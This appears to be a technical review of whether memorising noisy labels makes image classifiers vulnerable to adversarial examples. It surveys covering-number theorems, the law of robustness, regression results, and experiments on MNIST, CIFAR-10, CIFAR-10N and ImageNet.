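Digits occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images, which helps, but probably not enough. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated that 86 directions account for 90% of the variance in MNIST. Even if only those directions mattered, and the budget were large enough that each needed cutting into just two pieces, the grid would have about 8 × 10²⁵ cells. Digits may well leave most of those cells empty, but with 10% of labels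 flipped, the covering number would have to be about 90 or lower for 60,000 examples to guarantee an adversarial error of 25%.

No proof that covers every interpolating classifier can remove this problem. In Proposition 4, Paleka and Sanyal construct an interpolating classifier that remains robust for data on a high-dimensional sphere, so a theorem this general cannot do much better than theirs.

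In a simplified case, the data are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, and every point truly belongs to the same class. Some of the training labels are flipped, and an artificial classifier is wrong only at those training points. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1, as large as the sphere's radius, can fool it only on inputs within a distance of 1 from a mislabelled point. In 784 dimensions, the inputs that close to any one point make up less than one part in 10⁴⁹ of the sphere, so even 10¹⁸ fitted wrong labels would leave the adversarial error below 10⁻³¹.

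So the theorems are correct but guarantee almost nothing about image classifiers. Sanyal and colleagues note that classifiers are in practice much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them. If fitting wrong labels does make real networks easier to attack, the region they misclassify around each mislabelled training example must extend well beyond the example itself.

### How a model's tendencies can spread the damage

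An ordinary network that fits a wrong label is likely to misclassify a region around the mislabelled image too. The size and shape of that region depend on the model's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some ways of fitting the training data over others. The general theorems don't use inductive bias, so accounting for it is the obvious way to seek a stronger result.

In Theorem 7 of Paleka and Sanyal, the classifier's vulnerability comes almost entirely from the shape of the misclassified regions, which resemble the letter T. If the data lie along a horizontal line in a plane, a T stands on the line at each mislabelled example. The stem is extremely thin, so hardly any unaltered inputs fall inside it and test accuracy stays high. The bar at the top is wide and runs parallel to the line, a short distance above it. An attacker can therefore fool the classifier by moving an input straight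 up into the bar, without moving it along the line to the mislabelled example.

Suppose the line is 100 units long and the budget is 1 unit. The argument behind Theorem 2 divides the line into 100 cells and requires a wrong label in each. But if the bars are 50 units wide and sit 0.9 units above the line, a single mislabelled example near the middle makes half the data vulnerable. A classifier with this bias therefore becomes vulnerable after far fewer training examples than the general bound requires.

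Nobody has shown that neural networks draw regions like this around memorised labels. However, Melamed and colleagues proved that some networks are vulnerable in directions that lead away from the data. Their networks had one hidden layer and were trained on data that lie entirely within a flat subspace of the input space. Because the training inputs have no component pointing out of the subspace, training never updates the weights that respond to such components, and they keep their random starting values. These weights affect the output when an attacker pushes an input out of the subspace. A small push can be enough to change the predicted class, and the same push works on many different inputs.

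This result may not carry over well to image classifiers. CIFAR-10 images lie near a much smaller subspace, with 98 of 3,072 directions accounting for 90% of the variance, but not exactly in it. The theorem that guarantees a successful perturbation also requires the number of unused directions to be large compared with the number of hidden neurons. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, it applies only to networks with at most eight hidden neurons. A companion theorem has no such limit, but it shows only that the gradient in those directions is large. Melamed and colleagues found that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, made the networks more robust.

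Their result doesn't involve label noise, so it is awkward evidence for the T-shape idea. It supports the claim that a trained network can have misclassified regions just off the data, close to correctly classified inputs. But if those regions exist even when every label is correct, wrong labels may not be needed to explain much of a network's vulnerability, and memorising more of them might make little difference to it.

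Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, instead assume a specific learning procedure. For linear models with more parameters than training examples, they prove that the fit with the smallest parameters is always vulnerable in the benign overfitting setting, even when the true rule is robust. They have a similar result for two-layer networks whose weights barely change during training. Because they know which of the many interpolating models the procedure will pick, they don't have to account for artificial ones like the classifier on the sphere.

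### How the choice of representation matters

Inductive bias can also protect a model by preventing it from fitting wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues prove this with an example in which two models learn the same task but read the input in different forms, or representations. The result is Theorem 3 in their preprint and Theorem 2 in the conference version.

Each input is a number within 0.25 of a whole number, such as 2.9 or 5.1. Its true class depends on the binary digits of the nearest whole number. A hidden rule selects some of those digits, and the class is 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1s, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the rule selects the first and third digits from the right, inputs near 3 (011 in binary) belong to class 1 because one selected digit is a 1, and inputs near 5 (101) belong to class 0 because both are. The inputs lie near only a limited set of whole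 numbers, and each training label is wrong with a fixed probability below one half.

One model uses the input's binary digits and can learn only rules of this odd-or-even kind. It must assign 2.9 and 3.1 the same label, so it can't fit a wrong label surrounded by correct ones. With enough examples, most of the labels around each whole number are correct, and the true rule fits the training data best. The model then disagrees with the wrong training labels but makes no errors on new inputs, even under attacks with a budget below 1/4.

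The other model classifies points on the number line, assigning class 1 to those inside a set of intervals. It can fit each wrong label by adding a single point to the set or removing one, which leaves its test error at zero. But for any attack budget, however small, every model of this type that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least 10% once the training set is large enough.

The proof's choice of 10% is arbitrary, and every input can be vulnerable. Suppose the data fill ten intervals of length 1/2, each around a different whole number. Cutting each interval into ten pieces gives 100 equally full, single-class pieces, each 0.05 wide. Theorem 1 then applies with the same figures as before. With 10% of labels flipped, about 7,600 examples make every input vulnerable to a budget of 0.05.

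Both models classify new, unaltered inputs perfectly, so they have the same test accuracy, but they differ in their ability to memorise. The example is contrived, and it uses one-dimensional data, for which covering numbers are small and the general theorems are strong. It still shows that interpolating noisy labels can destroy robustness without reducing accuracy on the same task, and that a model can avoid this harm by leaving some training labels unfitted.

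Clean labels don't guarantee robustness either. Another example in Sanyal and colleagues' preprint has no label noise, and its two classes occupy discs that run side by side along a diagonal. A straight line can separate the discs but has to pass very close to them, so an attacker can push some inputs across it. A staircase-shaped boundary leaves more room on both sides and withstands the same attack completely. The straight line's guaranteed adversarial error is only 0.05%, but all of it comes from the model's bias toward straight boundaries.

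### An open conjecture about neural networks

None of these results settles what happens in an ordinary neural network that has memorised wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that networks have biases which make the problem much worse than the general theorem implies. They conjecture (Conjecture 1) that fitting noisy labels makes networks with one hidden layer vulnerable with far fewer training examples than Theorem 2 needs. They base this on experiments with synthetic data, and they still leave the question to future work in their later summary. Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture as of December 2026.

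The closest recent progress is on an older conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, the model for this one. They conjectured that if a network fits noisy labels, the fewer neurons it has per training example, the steeper its output must be at its steepest point. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves this, up to a logarithmic factor, for networks with one hidden layer and piecewise-linear activations, including the widely used ReLU.

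That doesn't settle Conjecture 1, because a function can be very steep in a few places that hardly any inputs come near. Adversarial error depends on how many inputs lie close to a misclassified region, which can't be determined from a bound on the steepest slope. Shmalo also shows that when the training points are well separated in a high-dimensional space, a network with two hidden neurons per example can fit all the labels without becoming steep anywhere. This suggests that a proof of Conjecture 1 would have to limit the network's width or establish something about which solutions training finds.

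Stronger results exist for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) proves that any model that fits noisy training data closely enough falls short of the best achievable robustness, and that more data can make this shortfall worse.

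## Proofs from regression: noise, smoothness and sample size

Theorists often study regression, in which a model predicts a number such as a car's fuel economy, because the mathematics is easier. A regression model's prediction usually changes gradually, rather than jumping at the boundary between two classes as a classifier's does, so vulnerability is how far the prediction moves when an attacker slightly changes the input. Noise is also easier to describe, because each training label is the true value plus a random error. The noise variance σ² is the average square of that error. A model whose training error is clearly below σ² has fitted some of the noise, which is the regression counterpart of memorising wrong labels.

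### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the steepest rate at which its output changes, meaning the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| ÷ ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of inputs. If L is 5, an attacker who moves an input by a distance of 0.1 can shift the prediction by at most 0.5. A small constant therefore guarantees robustness, but a function with a large constant may be steep in only some places.

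In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke proved that a model has to be steep to fit noise unless it has a great many parameters. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, restates their law with explicit constants. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples, each with a d-dimensional input, and its mean squared training error is at least ε below σ². Then with high probability, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors,

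L ≥ ε × √(nd ÷ p)

Merely fitting n labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a gentle slope takes about nd. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. To get below σ², the model's predictions have to rise and fall with the random errors in the labels.
2. The law assumes isoperimetry, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on nearly all inputs. Such a function varies too little to match much noise. The chance that one fixed function does so on n examples is about exp(−ndε²/L²).
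3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about ndε²/L², which rearranges to the law.

For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. A network with 11 million parameters has 220 parameters per training image, but p is still only a fourteenth of nd, so √(nd/p) is about 3.7. In a two-class version with labels of −1 and 1, flipping a share η of the labels gives a noise variance of 4η(1 − η). If a network interpolates with 10% of labels flipped, ε is 0.36 and the lower bound on its slope is 1.3. With 40% flipped, the bound is 3.6. The minimum slope therefore rises with the amount of noise fitted, whereas the covering-number guarantee stops rising once every cell has a fitted wrong label.

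These slopes are not steep. The law uses a scale on which a typical input has a length of about 1. At a slope of 3.6, moving a prediction from 1 to the class boundary at 0 requires changing the input by at least 0.28, more than a quarter of that length. Peter's explicit constants, which are not optimised, divide the bound by 512, so the minimum slope that the theorem guarantees here is below 0.01.

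The law gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that a model of this size needs to fit the noise, but training may produce a far larger one. Peter cites Bombari and colleagues, who found that random-features models, in which training adjusts only the last layer, stay non-robust however many parameters they have. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, estimated the constant during training on a small digit dataset. Their estimate grew to 63 times its starting value in a network 256 neurons wide, and to 40 times in one 65,536 neurons wide. They used estimates because computing the true constant is intractable. For a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, their upper and lower bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

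Some evidence supports what the law implies about network size. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of CIFAR-10 networks peaks when the networks are barely large enough to fit the training set.

The law's implications for images also depend on its assumptions. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, point out that if the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, d can be the dimension of that surface. In CIFAR-10, 98 directions hold 90% of the variance. With d = 98, nd would be 4.9 million, which is fewer than the network's parameters, so the bound would fall below 1. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, but the resulting bound grows only as ε × n^(1/d), which is about 1.004ε for CIFAR-10. The law also requires a limit on the size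 of the weights. As Shmalo notes, Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unlimited weights for which the law fails.

### Accurate linear models with unlimited adversarial risk

In a linear model, the Lipschitz constant is the length of the parameter vector, ‖θ̂‖. Hao and Zhang define adversarial risk as the average of the largest squared error an attacker can cause with an ℓ2 budget of α, compared with the true rule's prediction for the unaltered input. On average it lies between

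α²‖θ̂‖² + ordinary risk

and twice that amount. A model can therefore be almost perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs and still have a huge adversarial risk, if its parameter vector is long enough.

Benign overfitting produces such models. The model fits the random errors in the training labels using directions in which the inputs hardly vary, which requires large parameters in those directions. Hao and Zhang prove that ‖θ̂‖² is at least of order nσ²/V, where V is the total variance in those directions. In the benign setting, n/V grows without limit as the training set grows, so the adversarial risk also grows without limit if the noise is constant. In one of their examples, the noise variance shrinks as n^(−1/4), but the bound on ‖θ̂‖² still grows as n^(1/4), doubling when the training set becomes sixteen times larger.

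So having more parameters than training examples is not enough to make training produce a smooth fit, even where the law of robustness allows one.

In this setting, label noise clearly causes the loss of robustness. Hao and Zhang note that with noise-free labels, the smallest-parameter fit is a projection of the true parameter vector, so it can't be longer than that vector and stays robust. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) complicates this slightly by showing that, in related linear models, interpolation is less robust than a regularised fit even with clean labels. Hao and Zhang describe that effect as mild, and it doesn't grow without limit like the one they found.

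A penalty on large parameters shortens the vector. But Hao and Zhang prove that, under further conditions on the data, any penalty strong enough to keep the adversarial risk bounded also raises the ordinary risk, and the ratio of this risk to the unpenalised fit's keeps increasing as n grows.

### How closely a model can fit noise and stay robust

Hao and Zhang analyse one particular way of fitting the data. Peng and Yang, in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, instead work out the best robustness that any closely fitting model can achieve. They assume that the inputs are spread fairly evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and that the true function f* is smooth. A δ-interpolator is a model that comes within δ of every training label:

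|f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ| ≤ δ for every i

With δ = 0, this is exact interpolation.

Even the best unrestricted method has some adversarial risk. The true function changes within the attack radius r, and a finite sample leaves some uncertainty about it. A δ-interpolator has an additional term:

average over inputs x of E[ max (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² ]

The maximum is over the training points within r of x, ξᵢ is the random error in label i, and the subscript plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If the label of a nearby training point is 2 above the true value and δ is 0.5, the model's prediction at that point must be at least 1.5 too high. An attacker who moves the input there therefore causes a squared error of about 2.25 or more.

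No δ-interpolator can avoid this term, though some do no worse than it implies. Peng and Yang build one by taking a good smooth estimator and changing its values only at the training points, which does not increase the error when there is no attacker.

With Gaussian noise, the size of the extra term depends on δ as follows.

| Permitted error δ | Effect on adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| At least a certain multiple of √(log n) | Shrinks as fast as for the best unrestricted method |
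| Constant, or growing more slowly than √(log n) | Shrinks more slowly than any power of n, once r is about n^(−1/d) or more |
| At most a fixed multiple of the noise's standard deviation σ | Gains a term of order nr^d, stops shrinking once nr^d reaches about 1, and grows as log(nr^d) beyond that |

The quantity nr^d is roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach.

The guarantee in the first row covers every attack radius only if δ is at least as large as the largest error in the label noise, which is typically about 4.4σ among 50,000 Gaussian errors. A model allowed to miss every label by that much hardly needs to fit any noise, so the result doesn't show that moderate memorisation is harmless. δ also doesn't measure the share of wrong labels a network has memorised, because it limits the network's largest error on any label. A network that fits 99% of the labels exactly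 and misses the rest badly has a large δ.

### The curse of sample size

When a model fits its labels closely, more training data puts more noisy points within a fixed attack radius, and the largest random error among them tends to grow. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. More data normally improves accuracy, but once enough points are within the radius, the model's adversarial risk exceeds that of a model that always predicts zero.

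They tested this with one-dimensional simulations, using three known functions and adding noise with a variance of 0.5. For one of the functions and 80 training points, the median squared errors over 100 runs were:

| Method | Fit to the training labels | No attack | Attack radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | No requirement | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, altered at training points | Within about 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
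| The same, altered at training points | Within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with singular weights | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer network with the smallest weights | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods make the same predictions everywhere except at the training points, so they differ under attack only because of how closely they fit the labels. For another function, with a radius of 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 points lowered the ordinary local polynomial's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the error of the exact-fitting version with singular weights from 1.233 to 2.246.

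Peng and Yang also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict fuel economy from a car's weight and horsepower, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Its error under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042, with an attack radius of a tenth of each input's range. This experiment is weaker evidence about noise than the simulations because it had no comparison with noise-free labels. Khromov and Singh's measurements suggest that networks can become much steeper during training even without added noise.

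When the network used seven inputs instead of two, the error under attack rose less sharply. The theory predicts this because the same number of points is more spread out in more dimensions, so fewer are within the attacker's reach.

### From predicted numbers to image classes

Peng and Yang conclude that no improvement in architecture can give an interpolating network optimal robustness. Their result holds as the sample size n grows with the number of dimensions d fixed, but CIFAR-10 has far too few images for its dimension to approach that limit. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation radius r of 8/255 makes nr^d about 10⁻⁴⁶¹⁴, so the extra term is negligible. The radius at which the risk stops shrinking, n^(−1/d), is about 0.996, almost the whole range of a pixel value. The theorem assumes that images fill the cube evenly, which photographs don't, but even with 98 dimensions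 this radius would be about 0.9. The same problem limits the covering-number theorems.

The unlimited growth in risk, measured as squared error, doesn't carry over to classifiers either, because adversarial error can't exceed 100%. Most labels in a noisy image dataset are also exactly right, unlike in these regression models, where nearly every label is slightly wrong. A milder curse of sample size is still possible, because a larger training set with the same share of flipped labels has more wrong labels for an attacker to reach.

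The Lipschitz constant also needs a replacement, because a classifier predicts whichever class has the highest score. Multiplying every score by ten makes the scores ten times steeper but changes no predictions. Von Berg and colleagues therefore use the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier assigns to a different class. For a finite set of possible classifiers, under isoperimetry and some further conditions, they prove that fitting noisy labels limits this distance to about √(p/(nd)), up to constants. Here p is the logarithm of the number of possible classifiers, used in place of the parameter count. For CIFAR-10 the limit is about 0.018 when p equals the number of training images, and 0.27 when p is 11 million, on the same scale as before.

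They then trained fully connected and convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, each to at least 99% training accuracy. They estimated the average distance for each network by attacking every image with increasingly large perturbations. Wider networks had larger average distances, although the gains levelled off. These experiments varied network size but not the number of wrong labels fitted.

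## Experiments that add random wrong labels

The most direct test is to add wrong labels to a training set, train a network until it fits them, and then attack it. Sanyal and colleagues did this with an artificial two-image task, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adversarial error rose with the noise level in all three. The artificial task gives the best evidence that memorisation was responsible, because adding more noise to real datasets also changes a network in other ways.

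### The two-image task

In the artificial task, toy-MNIST, each of the 4,000 training examples is a copy of one of two MNIST pictures, a 0 or a 1, with random Gaussian noise added to every pixel. Sanyal and colleagues flipped a share η of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error. They then attacked it with 400 steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 64/255, about a quarter of the pixel range.

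The variance of the pixel noise determines whether the network can memorise wrong labels. When the variance is low, all copies of a picture look nearly alike, so the network has little to distinguish a mislabelled copy from a correctly labelled one. Higher variance gives each copy its own pattern of specks, which the network can use to identify it.

| Variance of pixel noise | Wrong labels | Test error | Adversarial error |
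|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Network cannot fit them | Low | Low |
| 0.3, low noise level | Network does not fit them | Zero | Zero |
| 0.3, higher noise level | Network begins to fit them | Very low | Rises rapidly |
| 0.5 | Network fits them all | Rises | Rises more |

Sanyal and colleagues describe a similar case in their earlier preprint. With a pixel variance of 1, adversarial error rose sharply across a range of noise levels while test error stayed close to zero.

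The results at a variance of 0.3 are the most informative. The network resisted the attack completely as long as it had not fitted the wrong labels, so their presence in the training set did no harm by itself. Adversarial error began to rise when training error fell below the noise level, which can happen only if the network has fitted some wrong labels. Test error hardly changed, so a general loss of accuracy does not explain the rise. Because test error was near zero, adversarial error and attack success rate were almost equal, and either measure supports the same conclusion.

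This comparison still doesn't fully isolate memorisation, because the noise level rose too. Comparing variances of 0.1 and 0.5 at the same noise level avoids that problem, but then the two networks have trained on different images.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Sanyal and colleagues replaced a share of the labels in the full MNIST dataset with labels drawn at random from all ten classes. They trained a network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones for 60 epochs, then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at several perturbation budgets. At any budget, adversarial error rose sharply with the noise level, while test error grew much more slowly. Results barely differed between runs.

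The conference version of Sanyal and colleagues' study, published at ICLR in 2021, adds CIFAR-10 experiments with three standard network designs: ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19. All three became more vulnerable as the noise level rose. Paleka and Sanyal later read approximate values off the paper's graph for DenseNet121. The attack needed a budget of about 0.004 to reach an adversarial error of 80% when 10% of labels were redrawn, but only about 0.001 when 70% were.

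These budgets are tiny for pixel values between 0 and 1, since 0.004 is about one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and 0.001 is about a quarter of a step. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small, so the result at 0.001 is better read as a measure of how close test images lie to misclassified regions than as a practical attack. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 steps, the difference between the two networks would probably disappear.

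The fourfold difference in attack budget probably exaggerates how much easier the noisier network is to attack, because adversarial error also counts images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the network's clean accuracy was 85% with 10% of labels redrawn and 45% with 70% redrawn. To reach an adversarial error of 80%, the attack would have to overturn 76% of the first network's correct predictions but only 56% of the second's.

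The attack may also have been rather coarse. Sanyal and colleagues used a PGD step size of 0.01 on MNIST and describe the CIFAR-10 runs as the same experiment. With a budget of 0.004, each pixel value can vary only within a range 0.008 wide, so a step of 0.01 always overshoots and PGD clips the value to the limit. After the first step, the attack would mostly try images in which every pixel value has changed by the full budget. An attack with smaller steps might have succeeded at smaller budgets.

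Paleka and Sanyal used the two DenseNet121 readings to test their theorem. In data with k dimensions, halving the budget multiplies the covering number by about 2ᵏ, so the theorem requires about 2ᵏ times as many wrong labels to guarantee the same error. In the experiment, seven times as many wrong labels cut the required budget to a quarter. To match that result, 4ᵏ would have to equal 7, which makes k about 1.4, but CIFAR-10 images vary in more than two dimensions. With 98 dimensions, the same increase in wrong labels would reduce the budget by only 2%.

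They conclude that label noise harms real networks far more than the theorem predicts. However, in their calculation they attribute the whole 80% error to fitted wrong labels, when some of it is ordinary mistakes and some is vulnerability that the network would have had with clean labels. Subtracting both could change the estimate of k considerably.

### Where the adversarial examples lie

To examine how the toy-MNIST network represents adversarial examples, Sanyal and colleagues also projected the activations just before its last layer onto two dimensions. Most of the adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training images. For example, when the attack made the network classify a 0 as a 1, the altered image usually lay close to training 0s labelled "1".

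The network represents these images similarly, but their pixels are far apart. With a pixel-noise variance of 0.3, two copies of the same picture typically differ by about 0.77 at each pixel, three times the attacker's budget. The chance that they differ by less than the budget at all 784 pixels is negligible. So the attacker can't be turning a new image into an exact copy of a mislabelled one, as in the proof of Theorem 1. More likely, the network has learned to respond to some of the specks that distinguish the mislabelled images, and the attacker can trigger this response with a much fainter pattern. In that case, memorising a wrong label would cause errors well beyond the mislabelled image itself.

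The clustering is weaker evidence than it looks. The last layer separates the two classes with a straight boundary, so every image the network classifies as a 1 must lie on the same side of it. This guarantees some closeness between adversarial 0s and mislabelled 0s. A two-dimensional projection can also make distant points look close. Distances measured in the full set of activations would be more convincing, especially if they showed that the adversarial 0s were nearer to the mislabelled 0s than to genuine 1s.

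### Stopping before the noise is fitted

In the same experiment, the toy-MNIST network classified the correctly labelled training images well by iteration 20 but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. By iteration 160 it had fitted them all, and the attack produced many more adversarial examples than at iteration 20. Sanyal and colleagues infer that stopping training early reduces vulnerability by preventing the network from memorising wrong labels.

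This comparison holds the images, the labels and the network's design fixed, so neither the noise level nor the number of correct labels can explain the difference. But the later network had also trained eight times as long, and longer training can bring the decision boundary closer to images even when nobody has added wrong labels. (The decision boundary is the set of points where the network's predicted class changes.)

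In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. After each epoch, they estimated the distance from images to the decision boundary using DeepFool, an attack that approximates the network with a linear classifier, moves the image to that classifier's nearest boundary, and repeats until the prediction changes. The average distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined for the rest of training, even when training and test errors were already low. It was about the same for training and test images.

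Mickisch and colleagues doubt that overfitting explains why the distance shrank, because it shrank even while test error was still improving. They have no firm explanation. Whatever the cause, an early-stopping experiment needs a control in which the same network is trained on correct labels and attacked at the same two points in training. Memorisation could explain only the extra increase in vulnerability with noisy labels.

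Toy-MNIST has a partial substitute for this control. With a pixel variance of 0.3 and a low noise level, adversarial error was zero at the end of training, even though training aimed for zero training error and had presumably run for some time. Longer training alone therefore doesn't seem to make that network vulnerable. This is weaker evidence for CIFAR-10, where Mickisch and colleagues found that the boundary moved closer without any added noise.

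### Separating wrong labels from their side effects

Raising the noise level on a real dataset has at least three side effects. The network makes more ordinary mistakes, it may need longer training to fit all the labels, and it has fewer correct examples to learn useful features from. Training length is probably not a problem in the full MNIST experiment, which used a 60-epoch schedule, but the other two side effects still apply.

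Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, provide a partial replication with a useful control. They trained convolutional networks on three versions of CIFAR-10:

- the original images and labels
- the original images with 10% of the labels flipped to another class
- the original labels with 10% of the images replaced by random pixels

For each of 10,000 training images, they then searched for the nearest point at which each network's prediction changed. The distance to that point is the image's margin, so an attacker needs a smaller perturbation when the margin is smaller. They included only images that the network classified correctly, to keep ordinary mistakes out of the result.

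The networks trained with wrong labels had clearly smaller margins on the correctly labelled images. Those trained with random-pixel images had about the same margins on ordinary images as the networks trained on the original data, especially when the networks were large.

The random-pixel images contain nothing that would help a network predict their labels, so it has to memorise them individually. They also reduce the number of useful training examples by the same 10% as the flipped labels. Every CIFAR-10 network trained for 500 epochs. The smaller margins therefore can't be due simply to memorising arbitrary examples, losing a tenth of the useful ones, or training for longer. The effect seems to be specific to wrong labels on realistic images.

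Theunissen and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST with 20% noise, but they trained the networks with wrong labels for 1,000 epochs and the others for 100, so training length could have contributed. Poorer features could also have contributed, because a network can learn misleading patterns from wrong labels, whereas random pixels resemble nothing in the real data. The study measured margins only on training images. Mickisch and colleagues found similar margins on training and test images, but their networks had no added label noise.

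### How much proximity explains

Theunissen and colleagues suggest that margins shrink because mislabelled images lie close to correctly labelled ones. If a network fits two images with different labels, its decision boundary must pass between them, so neither image's margin can exceed the distance between them. A wrong label can therefore lower the maximum possible margin of every nearby image.

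*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compares this maximum with networks' actual margins. On MNIST, adding wrong labels drastically lowered the maximum for many images, including correctly labelled ones. But distance to the nearest differently labelled image did not fully explain the actual margins, especially those of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the toy-MNIST result, where the attacker could fool the network with images that were far from any mislabelled image in pixel distance.

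A network's size also affects how it fits wrong labels. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) examines CIFAR-10 networks of different widths, all trained with 20% label noise. The loss changed most sharply around training images in networks barely large enough to fit the training set, and this peak in sharpness was much more pronounced for mislabelled images. Much larger networks fitted the same wrong labels smoothly and confidently, and predicted them over larger volumes around each mislabelled image.

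A larger misclassified volume gives an attacker a bigger target, but a smoother function usually takes a larger perturbation to change, so the net effect on robustness isn't obvious. In Theunissen and colleagues' experiments, average margins grew with network size for both correctly labelled and mislabelled images. Two networks that have memorised every wrong label can therefore differ in vulnerability, even though both would have 100% accuracy on the noisy subset.

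### Changing memorisation at a fixed noise level

Few researchers have followed up the original experiments directly, and surveys disagree about what to conclude. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) states that memorising mislabelled data harms robustness, citing Sanyal and colleagues. Wei and colleagues note a lack of relevant studies and infer that memorisation is not the source of adversarial vulnerability. They attribute it to "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the correct class but that a small perturbation can reverse. The two views are compatible if non-robust features make a network vulnerable even when every label is correct, and memorising wrong labels makes it more vulnerable.

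A better test would vary memorisation while keeping the noisy dataset the same, which methods such as early-learning regularisation make possible. Liu and colleagues trained one 34-layer network that memorised its flipped CIFAR-10 labels, and another with this regularisation that kept learning from the correct labels without memorising the wrong ones. They studied accuracy, but the two networks have the same design and training data, so attacking both would provide such a test. The regularised network would also be more accurate, so a fair comparison would attack only images that both networks classify correctly.

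In 2026, Becker and colleagues similarly varied memorisation using their regulariser, which makes random labels harder to predict. On ImageNet with 10% label noise, a vision transformer trained with the regulariser fitted fewer wrong labels, while its accuracy on the correctly labelled training images stayed high. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, could reduce the fit to wrong labels almost to zero.

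They also tested whether the regulariser improves robustness, but on a transformer trained without added label noise. The table shows its accuracy under three attacks and under random pixel noise. APGD-T is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically and targets specific wrong classes. The last two columns show the share of correct predictions lost, calculated from the clean accuracies of about 67.0% and 68.5%.

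| Change to the image | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, regularised | Correct predictions lost, ordinary | Correct predictions lost, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16.6% | 18.0% | 75% | 74% |
| FGSM | 23.4% | 24.9% | 65% | 64% |
| APGD-T | 17.6% | 18.5% | 74% | 73% |
| Random noise | 25.1% | 26.2% | 63% | 62% |

The regularised network did slightly better in every row, but each attack overturned nearly the same share of correct predictions in both networks. The improvement was about as large against random noise, which involves no attacker, so the regulariser may have made the network somewhat better in general. It reduced memorisation much more. In a separate check, a newly trained prediction head recovered only 14.65% of the random labels from a regularised network, compared with about 70% from an ordinary one.

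A large drop in this kind of memorisation therefore brought only a small gain in robustness. That is evidence against a strong general link, but weaker evidence about random wrong labels, because Becker and colleagues did not attack the networks they had trained with 10% label noise. The only wrong labels used to train the networks they did attack were ImageNet's own, which came from human mistakes and may do less harm than random ones. Attacking the networks trained with label noise would be a simple extension, but as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published a controlled test of this kind on photographs.

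## Human labelling mistakes compared with random ones

Most of the wrong labels in the experiments described so far were assigned at random. In real datasets, wrong labels often come from people, who are far more likely to mistake a truck for a car than for a frog. A network that has fitted human mistakes seems harder to attack than one that has fitted the same number of random ones, but the direct evidence is a single experiment, and the explanation for its result is still uncertain.

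### CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has five sets of labels, and a label counts as an error if it differs from the official CIFAR-10 label.

| Label set | Label used for each image | Wrong labels |
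|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | The majority's choice, or a random one of the three if all differ | 9.03% |
| Random 1, 2 and 3 | The first, second or third worker's choice | 17.23%, 18.12% and 17.64% |
| Worst | A wrong label if any worker gave one | 40.21% |

All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images, so at least one of them was wrong about each of the other 39.73%. The "worst" set has wrong labels for 40.21% of the images, so all three workers must have given the same wrong label to the difference, about 240 images. If they had made mistakes at the same rates but independently and at random, they would have done this for only about three images. People evidently tend to make the same mistakes about the same pictures, though some of the 240 may be errors in CIFAR-10's own labels.

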